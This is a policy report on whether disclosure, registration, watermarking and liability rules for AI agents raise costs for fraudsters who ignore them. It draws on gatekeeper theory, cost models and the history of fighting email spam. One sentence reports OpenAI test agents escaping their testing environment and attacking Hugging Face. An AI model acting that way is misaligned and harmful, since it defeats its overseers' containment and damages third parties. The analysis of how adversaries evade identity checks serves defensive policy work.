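# Rules for AI agents that only honest operators obey: which controls raise costs for adversaries

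## Which controls on AI agents have been proposed, and whom do they bind?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks through tools, websites or accounts with limited human supervision. Businesses use agents to write software and deal with customers, individuals use them to run errands online, and criminals can use them too. Governments and researchers have proposed four broad kinds of rules. Disclosure rules require that people be told they are dealing with a machine. Registration rules put agents, or the companies that make them, on a list. Watermarking rules require a machine-detectable signal in AI-generated text, images, audio or video. Liability rules make people pay for the harm their agents do.

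The usual objection to all four is asymmetric compliance, meaning that law-abiding parties bear the cost of a rule while its targets ignore it. For example, a travel company with a booking agent will add the disclosure, file the forms and pay a lawyer to check them, but the fraudsters the rule was meant to stop will do none of this.

The second, more serious part of the objection is that a disclosure rule helps the fraudsters who ignore it. When honest operators obey the rule, people get used to machines that announce themselves, so a caller who makes no announcement sounds more human than before.

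The classic example is Bellovin's *The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (2003), an April Fools' Day joke published as RFC 3514 in the series of memos where internet engineers publish their standards. According to the memo, firewalls have trouble telling malicious traffic from traffic that is merely unusual. It proposes using the one spare bit in the header, the block of addressing information at the front of every packet of data. Harmless packets have this "evil bit" set to 0, attack programs "MUST" set it to 1, and firewalls must drop every packet with the bit set to 1. Its security section notes that firewalls will not work properly if the bit is set wrongly. According to Wikipedia's *Evil bit*, the term now refers to any simple technical fix to a social problem that needs the willing participation of malicious people.

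People usually cite the evil bit as a rule that relies on attackers to report themselves. The memo also makes trust the default treatment (what happens to a call, message or agent that carries no credential), and this defect matters as much for AI agents. Under the memo, firewalls must not drop a packet whose bit is 0, and the receiving computer must assume that such a packet is harmless. A rule for AI agents could depend on self-reporting and still set a different default.

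### Agents, operators and adversaries

The definition of an agent given above is close to the one in Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal study of how the European Union's AI Act handles agents. Legislators drafted the Act before agents were in wide use, but most agents fall under it because they fit its broad definition of an "AI system".

In this report, a developer makes an agent, and an operator is the person or organisation that sets it running and directs it. We avoid the term "deployer" because legal and technical sources define it differently. The AI Act separates the "provider", who develops a system and offers it or puts it into service under their own name, from the "deployer", who uses a system under their own authority. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving agents identifiers similar to serial numbers. It uses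 "deployer" for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that runs AI systems for users, which is much closer to the Act's provider.

The Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat any activity that regularly brings in money as professional, so a career fraudster seems to count as a deployer. Someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media does not, although other laws may apply.

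An adversary is an operator who intends harm or fraud and will break a rule when doing so is in their interest. This definition allows that a rule may change what is in their interest.

### Four families of control

**Disclosure.** Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, add that an agent should disclose both that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The duty does not cover agents that exchange messages only with other software and produce no output meant for a human.

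The duty to disclose therefore falls on the developer. An operator who rents a commercial agent gets a product with the disclosure already built in, and would have to circumvent it. Article 50 also covers open-source systems, but the guidelines exempt the makers of open-source components, including models, that do not amount to a complete system. Anyone who develops a system and puts it into service under their own name becomes its provider, even if they are its only user. But this means that when a fraudster assembles an agent at home from free parts, the duty falls on the fraudster, and the rule, like the evil bit, seems to depend on the wrongdoer's compliance.

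**Registration.** This term covers two different things. One is the registration of companies and their services. New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to register with the state. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, which few phone scammers are likely to meet. China's requirements are broader. Providers of generative AI services there must file their algorithms with the central internet regulator and the service itself with its provincial office, according to Yin, Deng and colleagues in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

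Registration of agents themselves is still mostly at the planning stage. In the United States, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, describes a bill, the AI AGENT Act, that would have the Federal Trade Commission keep a registry of trusted agents. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose pseudonymous identifiers that a registry could trace to a responsible person. In May, China's government issued a national policy framework for agents, which MLex's *China unveils first national framework for AI agents with tiered oversight* (2026) describes as graded by use and risk. According to the site Geopolitechs, the framework discusses registration platforms and digital identities for agents.

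Plans of this second sort work only if someone registers the agent and a gatekeeper checks whether it is registered. A gatekeeper is a third party, such as a bank, phone carrier or model provider, that can refuse a service an offender needs. If no gatekeeper ever checks, an operator loses nothing by leaving an agent unregistered.

**Watermarking.** Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic content to mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The operator does not have to do anything. On paper, this makes watermarking the family of controls least like the evil bit, since the mark is present unless someone removes it or uses a generator that never added it. But a mark helps only if someone checks for it, and the Act does not require platforms that only pass content along to do so. The Commission "strongly encouraged" them to preserve the marks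 and help people detect them. The duty also excludes much of what agents produce. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, source code and output that travels only between machines are exempt.

**Operator liability.** California's AB 316 bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the statute's text as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. The law therefore covers both developers and operators. It is a modest measure because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, as CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) notes, and plaintiffs still need a claim to bring.

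Such a rule requires no one to act in advance. After the harm, the victim has to identify the operator, sue and collect. The careful travel company can be found and made to pay, but an adversary may be impossible to find or may be judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay what a court or agency imposes or is beyond their reach.

| Control | Law | Status in early December 2026 | What a violator risks |
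|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Applies since 2 August 2026 (European Commission) | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Registration (companies) | New York RAISE Act | Portal open; developers must register by 1 January 2027 (Chip Dispatch) | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Watermarking | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Applies since 2 August 2026 to new systems, and since 2 December to those already on the market (European Commission) | Same as for disclosure |
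| Operator liability | California AB 316 | In effect since 1 January 2026 | No separate penalty; loss of a defence in a suit for damages |

EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives the date for AB 316. The European rules are too new to have much of an enforcement record. National authorities will do most of the enforcement, and Poland's office, which opened on 28 October, was the first in the EU to be fully set up, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). According to the same report, common technical standards for marking were still unfinished.

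These laws place surprisingly few demands on malicious operators. Three of the four laws in the table are addressed mainly to developers, rather than to the fraudsters the objection assumes will ignore them. Many of these developers are large companies with offices, assets and lawyers, and they will mostly comply. It is unclear whether their compliance hinders adversaries, and the legislators do not seem to have given this much thought. Gardhouse and colleagues find that relatively little of the AI Act deals with malicious misuse of agents. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models covers much more, including extensive measures to prevent misuse, but it too is addressed to the companies that make the models.

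### Four kinds of adversary

Malicious operators differ in what they want from an agent and how much extra cost they could absorb, so a rule that would ruin one may barely affect another. Four kinds are worth distinguishing.

Careless rule-breakers want convenience. They include small sellers whose agents post reviews without disclosing that they are AI, and hobbyists who never read the terms of service. Few of them set out to harm anyone, so they barely fit the definition of an adversary, but they belong here because the objection counts everyone who fails to comply. They will tolerate almost no extra trouble. If getting round a built-in disclosure takes an afternoon, or breaking the rules gets a single account suspended, they may find it easier to comply.

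High-volume fraudsters want scale, and an agent lets them hold thousands of conversations at once without paying anyone to type. But each attempt is worth very little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one attempt in 100,000 succeeds and a success brings in $1,000. The average attempt is then worth one cent, and any measure that adds more than a cent per attempt makes the business unprofitable, even for a fraudster who is rich overall. Adversary cost is therefore what matters for this group. It is what an offender must spend or risk per attempt, including the replacement of accounts, phone numbers or bank relationships that get shut down.

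Well-funded targeted criminals want one large payment from a carefully chosen victim, such as a finance department that can be talked into a transfer. They can use an agent for research, patient correspondence and impersonation. Suppose an attempt has a one in ten chance of yielding $500,000. It is worth $50,000 on average, so a $1,000 clean identity would take only 2% of that. A cost a hundred thousand times larger than a high-volume fraudster's profit would therefore barely affect this group. Delay, a second person who checks the request, and the risk of being caught are greater threats to them.

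States want intelligence, influence or disruption and often do not need to make a profit, so money is a weak constraint on them and a registration fee is unlikely to deter them. Identity checks are also weak, since a government can issue genuine documents to its own people and set up real companies to employ them. Exposure may harm a state if it spoils an operation or brings retaliation.

These categories overlap. Some criminals work for governments, and some high-volume fraudsters hand their most promising victims to a specialist. The categories also leave out agents that do harm nobody asked for. For example, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes OpenAI test agents that escaped their testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

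### Three claims in one objection

With these distinctions in place, the objection turns out to be a short chain of claims:

1. Adversaries will not comply with the rule.
2. Therefore the rule does not affect them.
3. Therefore the rule is not worth having.

The chain of reasoning is sound for the evil bit because attackers will not set the bit, the memo forbids anyone to treat them worse for leaving it unset, and the scheme has no other purpose. But neither "therefore" in the chain follows from logic alone, so each needs its own argument.

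The first claim, a prediction about behaviour, is very plausible for states and for criminals who choose specific targets, but rather less so for careless operators. It also assumes that the adversary is the one who has to comply. Where the duty falls on a developer, we must instead predict whether the adversary can remove the safeguard or find a product without it.

An ID requirement for AI agents could hinder even operators who ignore it, if the services they rely on enforce it. Chan and colleagues consider a user who launches an agent to make scam calls. They concede that this user could choose a company that issues no IDs, or run the agent privately, but reply that the telephone service could demand an ID before connecting the call. This would work only if the phone company wanted to ask for IDs and the scammer couldn't cheaply borrow or fake one.

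The argument for the third claim assumes that a rule's only purpose is to stop adversaries. The Commission's guidelines list fraud and impersonation among the reasons for transparency, but they also say that people who know they are talking to a machine can better judge how far to rely on it. That benefit comes from honest operators. The third claim can also be true when the second is false. For example, a rule that costs each fraudster a cent and each honest business a hundred dollars affects fraudsters but could still be a bad rule.

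## How can a rule affect people who do not obey it?

A fraudster who ignores a rule still has to deal with people who obey it. Phone companies, banks, potential victims and courts may all behave differently because the rule exists, and this can hurt the fraudster. There are five main ways it can happen:

- A gatekeeper refuses to serve operators who have not complied.
- People treat a missing credential as a warning sign.
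- Prosecutors find the breach of the rule easier to prove than the harm.
- Each attempt costs the offender more.
- The offender has something to lose.

### A gatekeeper refuses service

The standard theory of gatekeepers comes from law. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who are not the main wrongdoers but could have prevented the wrong. Examples include accountants whose clients commit fraud and employers who hire people without permission to work. Gatekeeper liability penalises such people for failing to withhold their cooperation.

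Zittrain's *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) applies the theory to the internet and lists Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty:

1. There is serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private reason to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
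4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

Suppose phone carriers had to refuse automated calls from unregistered agents. Phone fraud seems to meet the first two conditions, since many callers are abroad or anonymous and a carrier earns money from the calls it connects. The third condition is much harder to meet, because a scammer refused by nine carriers out of ten can buy service from the tenth. The fourth depends on what the carrier has to check. A carrier can easily look up a registration number, but judging whether a conversation is fraudulent takes a lot of work and is intrusive.

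Kraakman also divided gatekeepers into bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, such as accountants, who have long relationships with their clients and can watch and influence their clients' conduct. A phone carrier knows too little about its callers to be a good chaperone, but a registration scheme would let it act as a bouncer.

This assumes that the offender needs the gatekeeper. Zittrain's history ends with file-sharing, where that was becoming less true. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical impact on the use of such software, and the newest networks often had no central service that anyone could shut down. Likewise, a fraudster who runs a freely downloadable model at home doesn't need the model provider, but still needs a phone line and some way to receive money.

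Gatekeepers may also gain from the people they are supposed to turn away. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers*, a law review article, describes a "chronic failure" to enlist employers in American immigration enforcement. One likely reason is that an employer who turns a worker away loses that worker's labor. The article proposes giving victims, informants and even the targeted wrongdoers a reason to monitor the gatekeepers.

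*Intermediaries Revisited* notes that even the most established professional certifiers have faced repeated accusations of laxity, self-dealing and collusion, citing the credit rating agencies' failures in the 2008 financial crisis. A registrar of AI agents would have the same incentive to be lax if it depended on fees from the operators it registered.

Even a gatekeeper that does its job burdens innocent customers, who have to prove their innocence. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where adding it to the direct liability of individuals and companies deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives would. The article finds this very hard to show for corporate wrongdoing. It is probably easier to show for anonymous fraud, because direct liability achieves little there.

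### A missing credential becomes a warning sign

A business could treat agents that lack a credential with more suspicion, even if it doesn't refuse them. How much suspicion is reasonable depends on which other agents lack one.

Suppose 1,000 agents contact a business, of which 950 are honest and 50 are malicious. With no further information, the chance that any one of them is malicious is 5%. Now let a be the share of honest agents that carry a credential and b the share of malicious agents that do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an agent without a credential is malicious is

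50(1 − b) / [50(1 − b) + 950(1 − a)].

If half the honest agents carry the credential and no malicious one does, 525 agents lack it, and 50 of those, or 9.5%, are malicious. That is nearly double the 5% share among all agents, but an agent without the credential is still very probably honest. If 99% of honest agents carry it, only 59.5 agents lack it on average, and 84% of those are malicious.

| Honest agents with credential | Malicious agents with credential | Malicious share of agents without it | Malicious share of agents with it |
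|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 9.5% | 0% |
| 99% | 0% | 84% | 0% |
| 99% | 80% | 51% | 4% |
| 50% | 80% | 2% | 8% |

If few honest operators use credentials, a business that refuses every agent without one will turn away many honest customers. At 50% uptake among honest operators, it would lose 475 honest customers to stop 50 malicious ones, compared with nine or ten at 99% uptake.

In the third row, adversaries can fake the credential 80% of the time. An agent without it still has a 51% chance of being malicious, but refusing such agents now stops only 10 of the 50 malicious ones. The other 40 get through with a credential. Of the agents carrying one, 4% are malicious, compared with 5% of all agents, so a business would be making a mistake if it dropped its other checks for them.

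In the last row, malicious agents carry the credential more often than honest ones do, so having it is a mild sign of malice. This could happen early in a voluntary scheme, when fraudsters have a strong reason to look respectable and most honest firms have not yet applied.

The example also assumes that the business knows it is dealing with an agent. Suppose its phone line also receives calls from 9,000 honest humans, who need no credential. Even if 99% of honest agents carry a credential and nobody forges one, malicious agents make up only about 0.6% of callers without a credential, compared with 84% when there are no human callers. A missing credential is therefore much stronger evidence of a malicious agent on channels that only software uses.

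*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving each agent a unique identifier and non-transferable credentials that are limited in scope and time. Other parties could then verify whom they are dealing with, trace actions back to an agent, and intervene when it causes harm.

Agent cards, which are documents that describe what an agent can do and who operates it, do little to hinder malicious operators. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, the cards are self-declared, and a malicious operator can publish any card it likes.

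Cryptography helps with only part of the problem. In the scheme that *AgentDID* (2026) proposes, a "controller" creates an agent's cryptographic keys and registers its identity, and an "issuer" checks and signs claims about the agent. The scheme is designed so that an honest party almost never accepts a forged identity, but the paper assumes that the controller and issuer both do their jobs correctly. Such a scheme can stop a fraudster's agent from impersonating a bank's agent, but it does not stop the fraudster from obtaining a genuine credential under a false name. The 80% in the example would therefore depend mostly on how carefully issuers check their applicants.

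### The breach is easier to prove than the harm

In *Perversity, Futility, Jeopardy*, an economic analysis of gun control, Cook and Leitzel (1996) draw a comparison with drunk driving. The actual problem is unsafe driving, but the police cannot monitor all of it. A blood alcohol level over the legal limit suggests danger, though far from conclusively, and is easy to measure. The law therefore punishes driving over the limit, whether or not the driver was swerving.

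A registration rule for agents could work in the same way. To prove fraud, a prosecutor usually has to show deception, intent and loss, perhaps across thousands of victims who each lost a small sum. Proving that someone ran an unregistered agent might only require comparing call records with the registry. The authorities could also act before anyone lost money.

A penalty for breaking a rule helps only if the breach can be proved separately from the harm. Suppose a law required attackers to set the evil bit, a flag that marks a packet as malicious. To convict someone of leaving it unset, a prosecutor would first have to prove that the packet was an attack, and could then prosecute the attack itself.

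The breach must also be reasonably good evidence of harm. If half of honest operators never register, most of the people the authorities catch will be careless rather than malicious. Enforcement would then lose the authorities a lot of goodwill, and officials might reasonably stop enforcing the rule. Somebody must still connect the breach to a person, because breaking a second law does not make an anonymous caller easier to arrest.

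### Each attempt costs more

The effect of a rule on an offender's costs can be written as a simple model:

profit per attempt = p·v − c − F/n

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, v is the gain from a success and c is the running cost of an attempt. F is the price of an identity, such as an account or phone number, and n is the number of attempts it lasts before someone shuts it down.

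If a bulk fraudster succeeds once in every 10 million messages and gains $100 each time, a million messages bring in $10 on average. Researchers have measured success rates of this order for email spam. If an identity costs $0.25, a plausible price for a fake account, and lasts 10,000 messages, the fraudster needs 100 of them per million messages. They cost $25, so the fraudster loses $15 even before running costs. If each identity lasts 100,000 messages, the fraudster needs only ten, which cost $2.50, and makes a profit as long as running costs stay below $7.50 per million messages. With no running costs, the fraudster breaks even at 25,000 messages per identity.

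A criminal who targets specific victims might have a 1% chance of gaining $20,000 per attempt, which makes each attempt worth $200 on average. An identity that costs $0.25 hardly reduces that profit, even if the criminal uses a new one each time. To make these attempts unprofitable, the rule would have to raise the cost of an identity to nearly $200 per attempt, or reduce p or v instead.

In the model, shutting down an identity after a tenth as many messages has the same effect on the fraudster as charging ten times as much for it. Every honest newcomer would have to pay the higher price, whereas faster shutdown costs honest operators very little if the gatekeeper rarely makes mistakes, because they keep the same identity for years. A fee on every message would be even worse for honest operators than a higher identity price, since those who send the most would pay the most.

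In the model, AI agents could also undo a control that works today. Suppose an agent that can hold a conversation raises the bulk fraudster's success rate tenfold, to 1 in a million. A million messages would then bring in $100, and spending $25 on short-lived identities would no longer make the fraud unprofitable. Gatekeepers would have to shut down each identity within 2,500 messages instead of 25,000. But conversations cost more to run than bulk messages, so the net effect depends on how fast the price of running an agent falls.

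The model does not fit states, and it assumes that a fraudster has only one way to make money. In practice, fraudsters can switch to a channel where identities are cheaper or last longer, or target fewer, richer victims so that the price of an identity matters less. Switching usually lowers their profit, or they would have done it already, but the loss may be small.

### The offender has something to lose

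None of this has included punishment, which is the subject of the best-known economic theory of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an article from 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. In symbols, the expected utility of an offence is

q·U(Y − f) + (1 − q)·U(Y),

where q is the chance of conviction, Y the income from the offence (including any psychological satisfaction), f the punishment in money terms, and U the person's utility function. Becker's own letter for q is p. The number of offences a person commits then depends on q, on f, and on everything else that matters, such as the person's legal income and willingness to break the law.

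Becker's theory requires only that offenders tend to commit fewer offences when offending becomes a worse deal. He explicitly does not assume perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. The theory also does not require criminals to have special motives, since their "benefits and costs differ" from those of other people.

Even a small chance of conviction could matter to the bulk fraudster who earns $10 per million messages. If every million messages carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of conviction, the expected loss from a $10,000 fine would equal those earnings. But the fine has less effect if the fraudster cannot pay it, which is known as the judgment-proof problem. If a court can collect only $100, the expected loss falls to ten cents.

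Becker shows that, for offenders who are neutral towards risk, raising the chance of conviction by a given percentage deters as much as raising the fine by the same percentage. Judges commonly believe that raising the chance of conviction deters more, which in Becker's model implies that offenders like taking risks. Becker cites two early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that usually found the same pattern. If it also holds for fraud with AI agents, making operators easier to trace would deter more than a proportionate rise in fines. This is only suggestive, however, because automated fraud is very different from robbery in the 1960s.

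The operators with the most to lose usually cause the least trouble. A small seller may have a shop account with years of good ratings, while a fraudster with a hundred disposable accounts has no such stake in any of them. Cook and Leitzel add that some people, including many who are young, drunk or enraged, do not weigh consequences at all. This matters less for fraud committed with agents, which takes some planning.

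### Does the gun-law argument apply?

Cook and Leitzel argue that gun regulations may affect criminals' access to guns because the formal and informal markets are connected. They are responding to people who have objected for decades that criminals ignore gun laws. By their account, these people reason that regulations cannot affect criminals' access because they apply only to the formal market and criminals get their guns informally.

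The paper's example is a tax that adds $25 to the price of a new gun. Criminals who buy on the street do not pay this tax, but some lawful buyers switch from new guns to used ones, which pushes up the price of used guns. Over time fewer new guns enter circulation, and the price rises further. A teenager with little money may then buy a gun later or sell one sooner. Not every rule has this effect. A ban on sales to felons, for instance, will not raise the street price for felons unless informal sellers also risk prosecution.

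Some gun-rights supporters accept the point about incentives. A commentary from FEE, a libertarian foundation, lists the "over-motivated criminal" among the bad arguments for gun rights, because some would-be offenders are only weakly motivated and small obstacles will deter them.

Gun laws also provide some direct evidence. Virginia limited buyers to one handgun a month in 1993. A study that Cook and Leitzel cite found that, among guns recovered by police, those bought after the change were 36% less likely to be traced to Virginia, relative to other southeastern states, than those bought before it. This shows that the law disrupted one supply route, but traffickers may have turned to other states. Vital City's *The Case Against Futility* (2025) reports that gun violence rose after Missouri repealed its handgun permit requirement in 2007. It attributes part of the rise to prohibited people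 being able to buy guns more easily, either directly or through others who bought for them.

The philosopher Michael Huemer makes a more careful version of the argument in *Gun Rights and Noncompliance* (2016). He says we should judge a complete ban on private gun ownership by asking whether things would be better if only the people most likely to obey it did so, rather than if everyone did. He argues that someone prepared to commit armed robbery will hardly worry about a misdemeanour gun charge, so a ban would mostly disarm potential victims, which would help the criminals.

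Huemer's test defeats any argument for a rule that assumes everyone will obey it. It also shows how a rule can backfire when compliance leaves honest people more exposed. For example, if honest agents disclose that they are AIs, silent ones may sound human. But the test does not show that a rule has no effect on people who break it. Huemer's own comparison with drugs suggests that it does affect them, since he says that prohibition forces users to buy from criminals "at high prices". Whether the higher price is worth the violence and the burden on everyone else is a separate question that has to be settled case by case.

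The gun case closest to AI agents is probably the "ghost gun", a firearm that people assemble privately. Anyone with the right tools can make one, but according to Vital City, most of the surge in their criminal use between 2015 and 2022 came from easy-to-assemble kits that companies shipped without background checks. In 2022 a federal agency required the kits to go through licensed dealers, who had to check buyers. The rapid growth in ghost guns' share of the crime guns seized in California ended abruptly that year. The timing is not proof, but it suggests that many offenders wanted a convenient product and were not willing to build a gun from scratch.

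Offenders who want AI agents may be just as lazy, but the argument is weaker for software than for guns. Each gun kit has to be manufactured and shipped, whereas one person can package a model without safeguards and let everyone else copy it for almost nothing. Cook and Leitzel's argument about prices also depends on scarcity, and copying a program does not reduce its supply. Their argument applies much better to phone numbers, aged accounts and bank relationships, which fraudsters use up and have to replace.

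## What raised the costs of email spammers?

The United States required disclosures in commercial email more than twenty years before the EU's disclosure rules for AI took effect. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, in force since January 2004, allows unsolicited advertising by email but requires senders to identify it as advertising, give a physical address, avoid misleading subject lines and let recipients opt out. The law relies on senders to make these disclosures, just as a rule that AI agents must identify themselves relies on the agents to do so.

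### Honest senders complied and spammers did not

Legitimate companies complied unevenly at first and then fairly well. Inman (2004) reported that in early 2004 only 64% of the marketing emails tracked by the research firm JupiterResearch gave a street address, and 16% of marketers were still mailing people after the legal deadline for removing them. The following year, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used three accounts to sign up for mail from 100 top online retailers and then asked to be taken off the lists. Of those retailers, 89% honoured all three requests. In 2014 the Online Trust Alliance, a non-profit group, found that 10% of the top 200 online retailers violated American and Canadian anti-spam law.

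Spammers' compliance started low and fell. In a sample of 1,133 unsolicited advertisements that reached five mailboxes in June 2004, only 14.3% had a descriptive subject line, a postal address and a working opt-out. In a sample of 801 from autumn 2006, the figure was 5.7%. A handful of mailboxes may not be typical, but both samples left out obvious scams, so they probably overstate compliance. Internet News' *CAN-SPAM in Effect?* reports that the filtering company MX Logic also measured low compliance.

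Congress had also told the FTC to consider a stricter kind of disclosure, a fixed subject-line label such as "ADV:" that mail software could filter automatically. The FTC's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005) advised against the idea. Only law-abiding senders would add the label, according to a passage quoted in PrivacyClue's *FTC sez ADV is BS* (2005), and "Spammers would simply ignore such a requirement." ClickZ's *FTC to Congress* explains that filters would then block the legitimate marketers who had complied. The FTC had looked at 20 state laws and at national laws in Europe, Korea and Japan, none of which had worked, according to the anti-spam group CAUCE.

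Like the evil bit, the label could only hurt a sender who was honest enough to use it.

The Act gave the authorities something to enforce, and by late 2005 the FTC had brought 50 cases against 750 spammers, according to Internet News' *FTC: CAN-SPAM Is Working*. AOL said its members received 75% less spam in 2004 than in 2003. But MX Logic saw the total volume of spam rise in 2004, so better filters probably account for much of the drop at AOL, and an FTC official admitted that it was difficult to separate the effects of the Act from those of filters. The largest penalty on record under the Act is $2.95 million, according to Adaptive Security's *CAN-SPAM Act Requirements* (2026). It was imposed in 2024 on Verkada, a security camera maker and the kind of sender that regulators can easily find.

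### What a spam message earned

Working out what would hurt spammers requires knowing how much they earn. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured this by infiltrating Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that sent spam. Storm's machines fetched their instructions through other infected machines that acted as relays. The researchers ran eight relays of their own and changed the web links in the instructions passing through them. Storm still sent its usual spam, but people who clicked the altered links reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website, which showed an error at checkout.

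Over 26 days, the relays handled instructions for 347.6 million pharmacy messages, and mail servers accepted about 24% of them. The messages led to 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88. If all 28 purchases had gone through, that would be one sale per 12.4 million messages, or $7.86 in revenue per million messages.

The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet. If Storm had sent pharmacy spam continuously at the same rate, it would have brought in roughly $3.5 million a year, about half of which would probably have gone to the pharmacy. The business was healthy but fragile. Spam-sending services charged a little under $80 per million messages, about ten times what these messages earned, so the researchers suspected that Storm's owners were sending the pharmacy spam themselves. They warned against applying their figures to other campaigns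 because the figures were based on only 28 sales.

Filters were one reason that the messages earned so little. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the pharmacy messages sent to the researchers' test accounts at Gmail, Yahoo and Hotmail reached an inbox. Blacklists also worked quickly. Of the infected machines that a major blacklist added during the study, half were listed within an hour and a half of receiving their instructions. In the profit model above, this means that identities did not last long. But Storm could replace them, because its other campaigns, which tricked people into installing the malware, recruited an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 new machines a day.

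### Why a charge on every message would have failed

If a spam message earns less than a thousandth of a cent, even a tiny charge per message should make spam unprofitable. Few people wanted to pay for email, so in 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring computing time instead of money. Under this scheme, called proof of work, the sender's computer must solve a puzzle for each message. The puzzle is slow to solve but quick to check.

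How hard would the puzzle have to be? Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated this in two ways.

Suppose first that spammers buy their own computers. Each one costs about $1 a day, including electricity and its share of the purchase price, and the spammer wants to make another $1 in profit. Advertisers had once paid as much as 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought this price could return. At that price, 2,000 messages bring in $2, so the puzzle has to keep each machine below 2,000 messages a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, so each puzzle must take about 43 seconds.

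A more realistic assumption is that spammers use a million hijacked computers. To cut spam to 1% of legitimate mail, the puzzle must then limit each machine to 250 messages a day, so it must take 346 seconds to solve for each message.

Both limits were well above the average computer's legitimate traffic of about 60 messages a day, excluding mailing lists, which would have been exempt. But even the best puzzles ran four times faster on some machines than on others. If spammers bought fast computers, an honest sender with a slow one could send only about 500 messages a day under the first limit, roughly eight times the average. The second limit is about four times the average.

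Laurie and Clayton then checked the logs of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. On an ordinary weekday, 0.62% of customers sent more than eight times the average number of emails, and 1.56% sent more than four times the average. Many people also send their mail in a burst after switching on a computer, so when usage is measured by the hour, the puzzles would have hindered between 5% and 13% of legitimate users. Spammers could still have made money from the most profitable products.

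The calculation assumes that every sender solves a puzzle for every message. Adam Back, who invented the best-known puzzle of this kind, objected that senders could be required to solve one only when they first contact someone. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that this might change the figures but would add a lot of complications. Levine wrote in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain* (2018) that nothing important had changed by then.

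A per-message charge in time and equipment is unusually ill-suited to stopping spammers, because they would use other people's resources while honest senders would use their own.

### Cutting off a host

Another approach was to shut down infrastructure that many spammers shared. McColo, a hosting company in California, housed the servers that controlled several of the largest botnets. In November 2008 its internet providers disconnected it, and worldwide spam volume fell by roughly two-thirds within days, without honest senders having to do anything.

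By the following March, spam was back to about its earlier level. The botnets had lost their hosting provider, but others were available. The disconnection therefore raised the spammers' costs only once, though about four months of reduced spam was a good result for decisions made by a few companies.

### Following the money to the banks

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for a supplier that would be harder to replace. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010 and visited enough sites to cover 98% of the links. About 365 million links led to shops selling medicines, fake luxury goods or pirated software.

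Only 45 affiliate programmes ran these shops. An affiliate programme provides the shop, takes the payments and arranges delivery, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale.

The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised and 56 were fully paid. All but seven of the paid orders arrived. With help from the company that issued their payment cards, they identified the banks that had handled the transactions for the sellers, and found only 13. When the goods are weighted by the amount of spam advertising each programme, three of these banks handled payments for over 95% of them, and one of the three, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%.

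A service that many spammers share is a good target only if they can't easily replace it. A single Russian company had registered almost 40% of the spammers' domain names, but they could choose from about 900 accredited registrars, and a new domain could cost less than a dollar. Banks were harder to replace. A shop needed a merchant account to take card payments, and few banks would knowingly open one for such a risky business. When the researchers placed more orders over the next four months, many programmes had changed banks, but only one new bank had appeared.

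*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a second study by some of the same researchers, explains why losing a bank was so expensive. Banks that serve high-risk merchants commonly hold back 10% of each merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. A merchant whose account is closed can lose all the money held back.

| What the spammer must replace | Cost | Time |
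|---|---|---|
| Infected computer | From half a cent to about 20 cents, bought in bulk (Levchenko and colleagues) | On demand |
| Web hosting that resists complaints | From $30 a month (Levchenko and colleagues) | On demand |
| Domain name | Often under $1 in bulk (Levchenko and colleagues) | Minutes |
| Merchant account | Setup fees and the money held back, in many cases possibly over $1 million (McCoy and colleagues) | Days or weeks |

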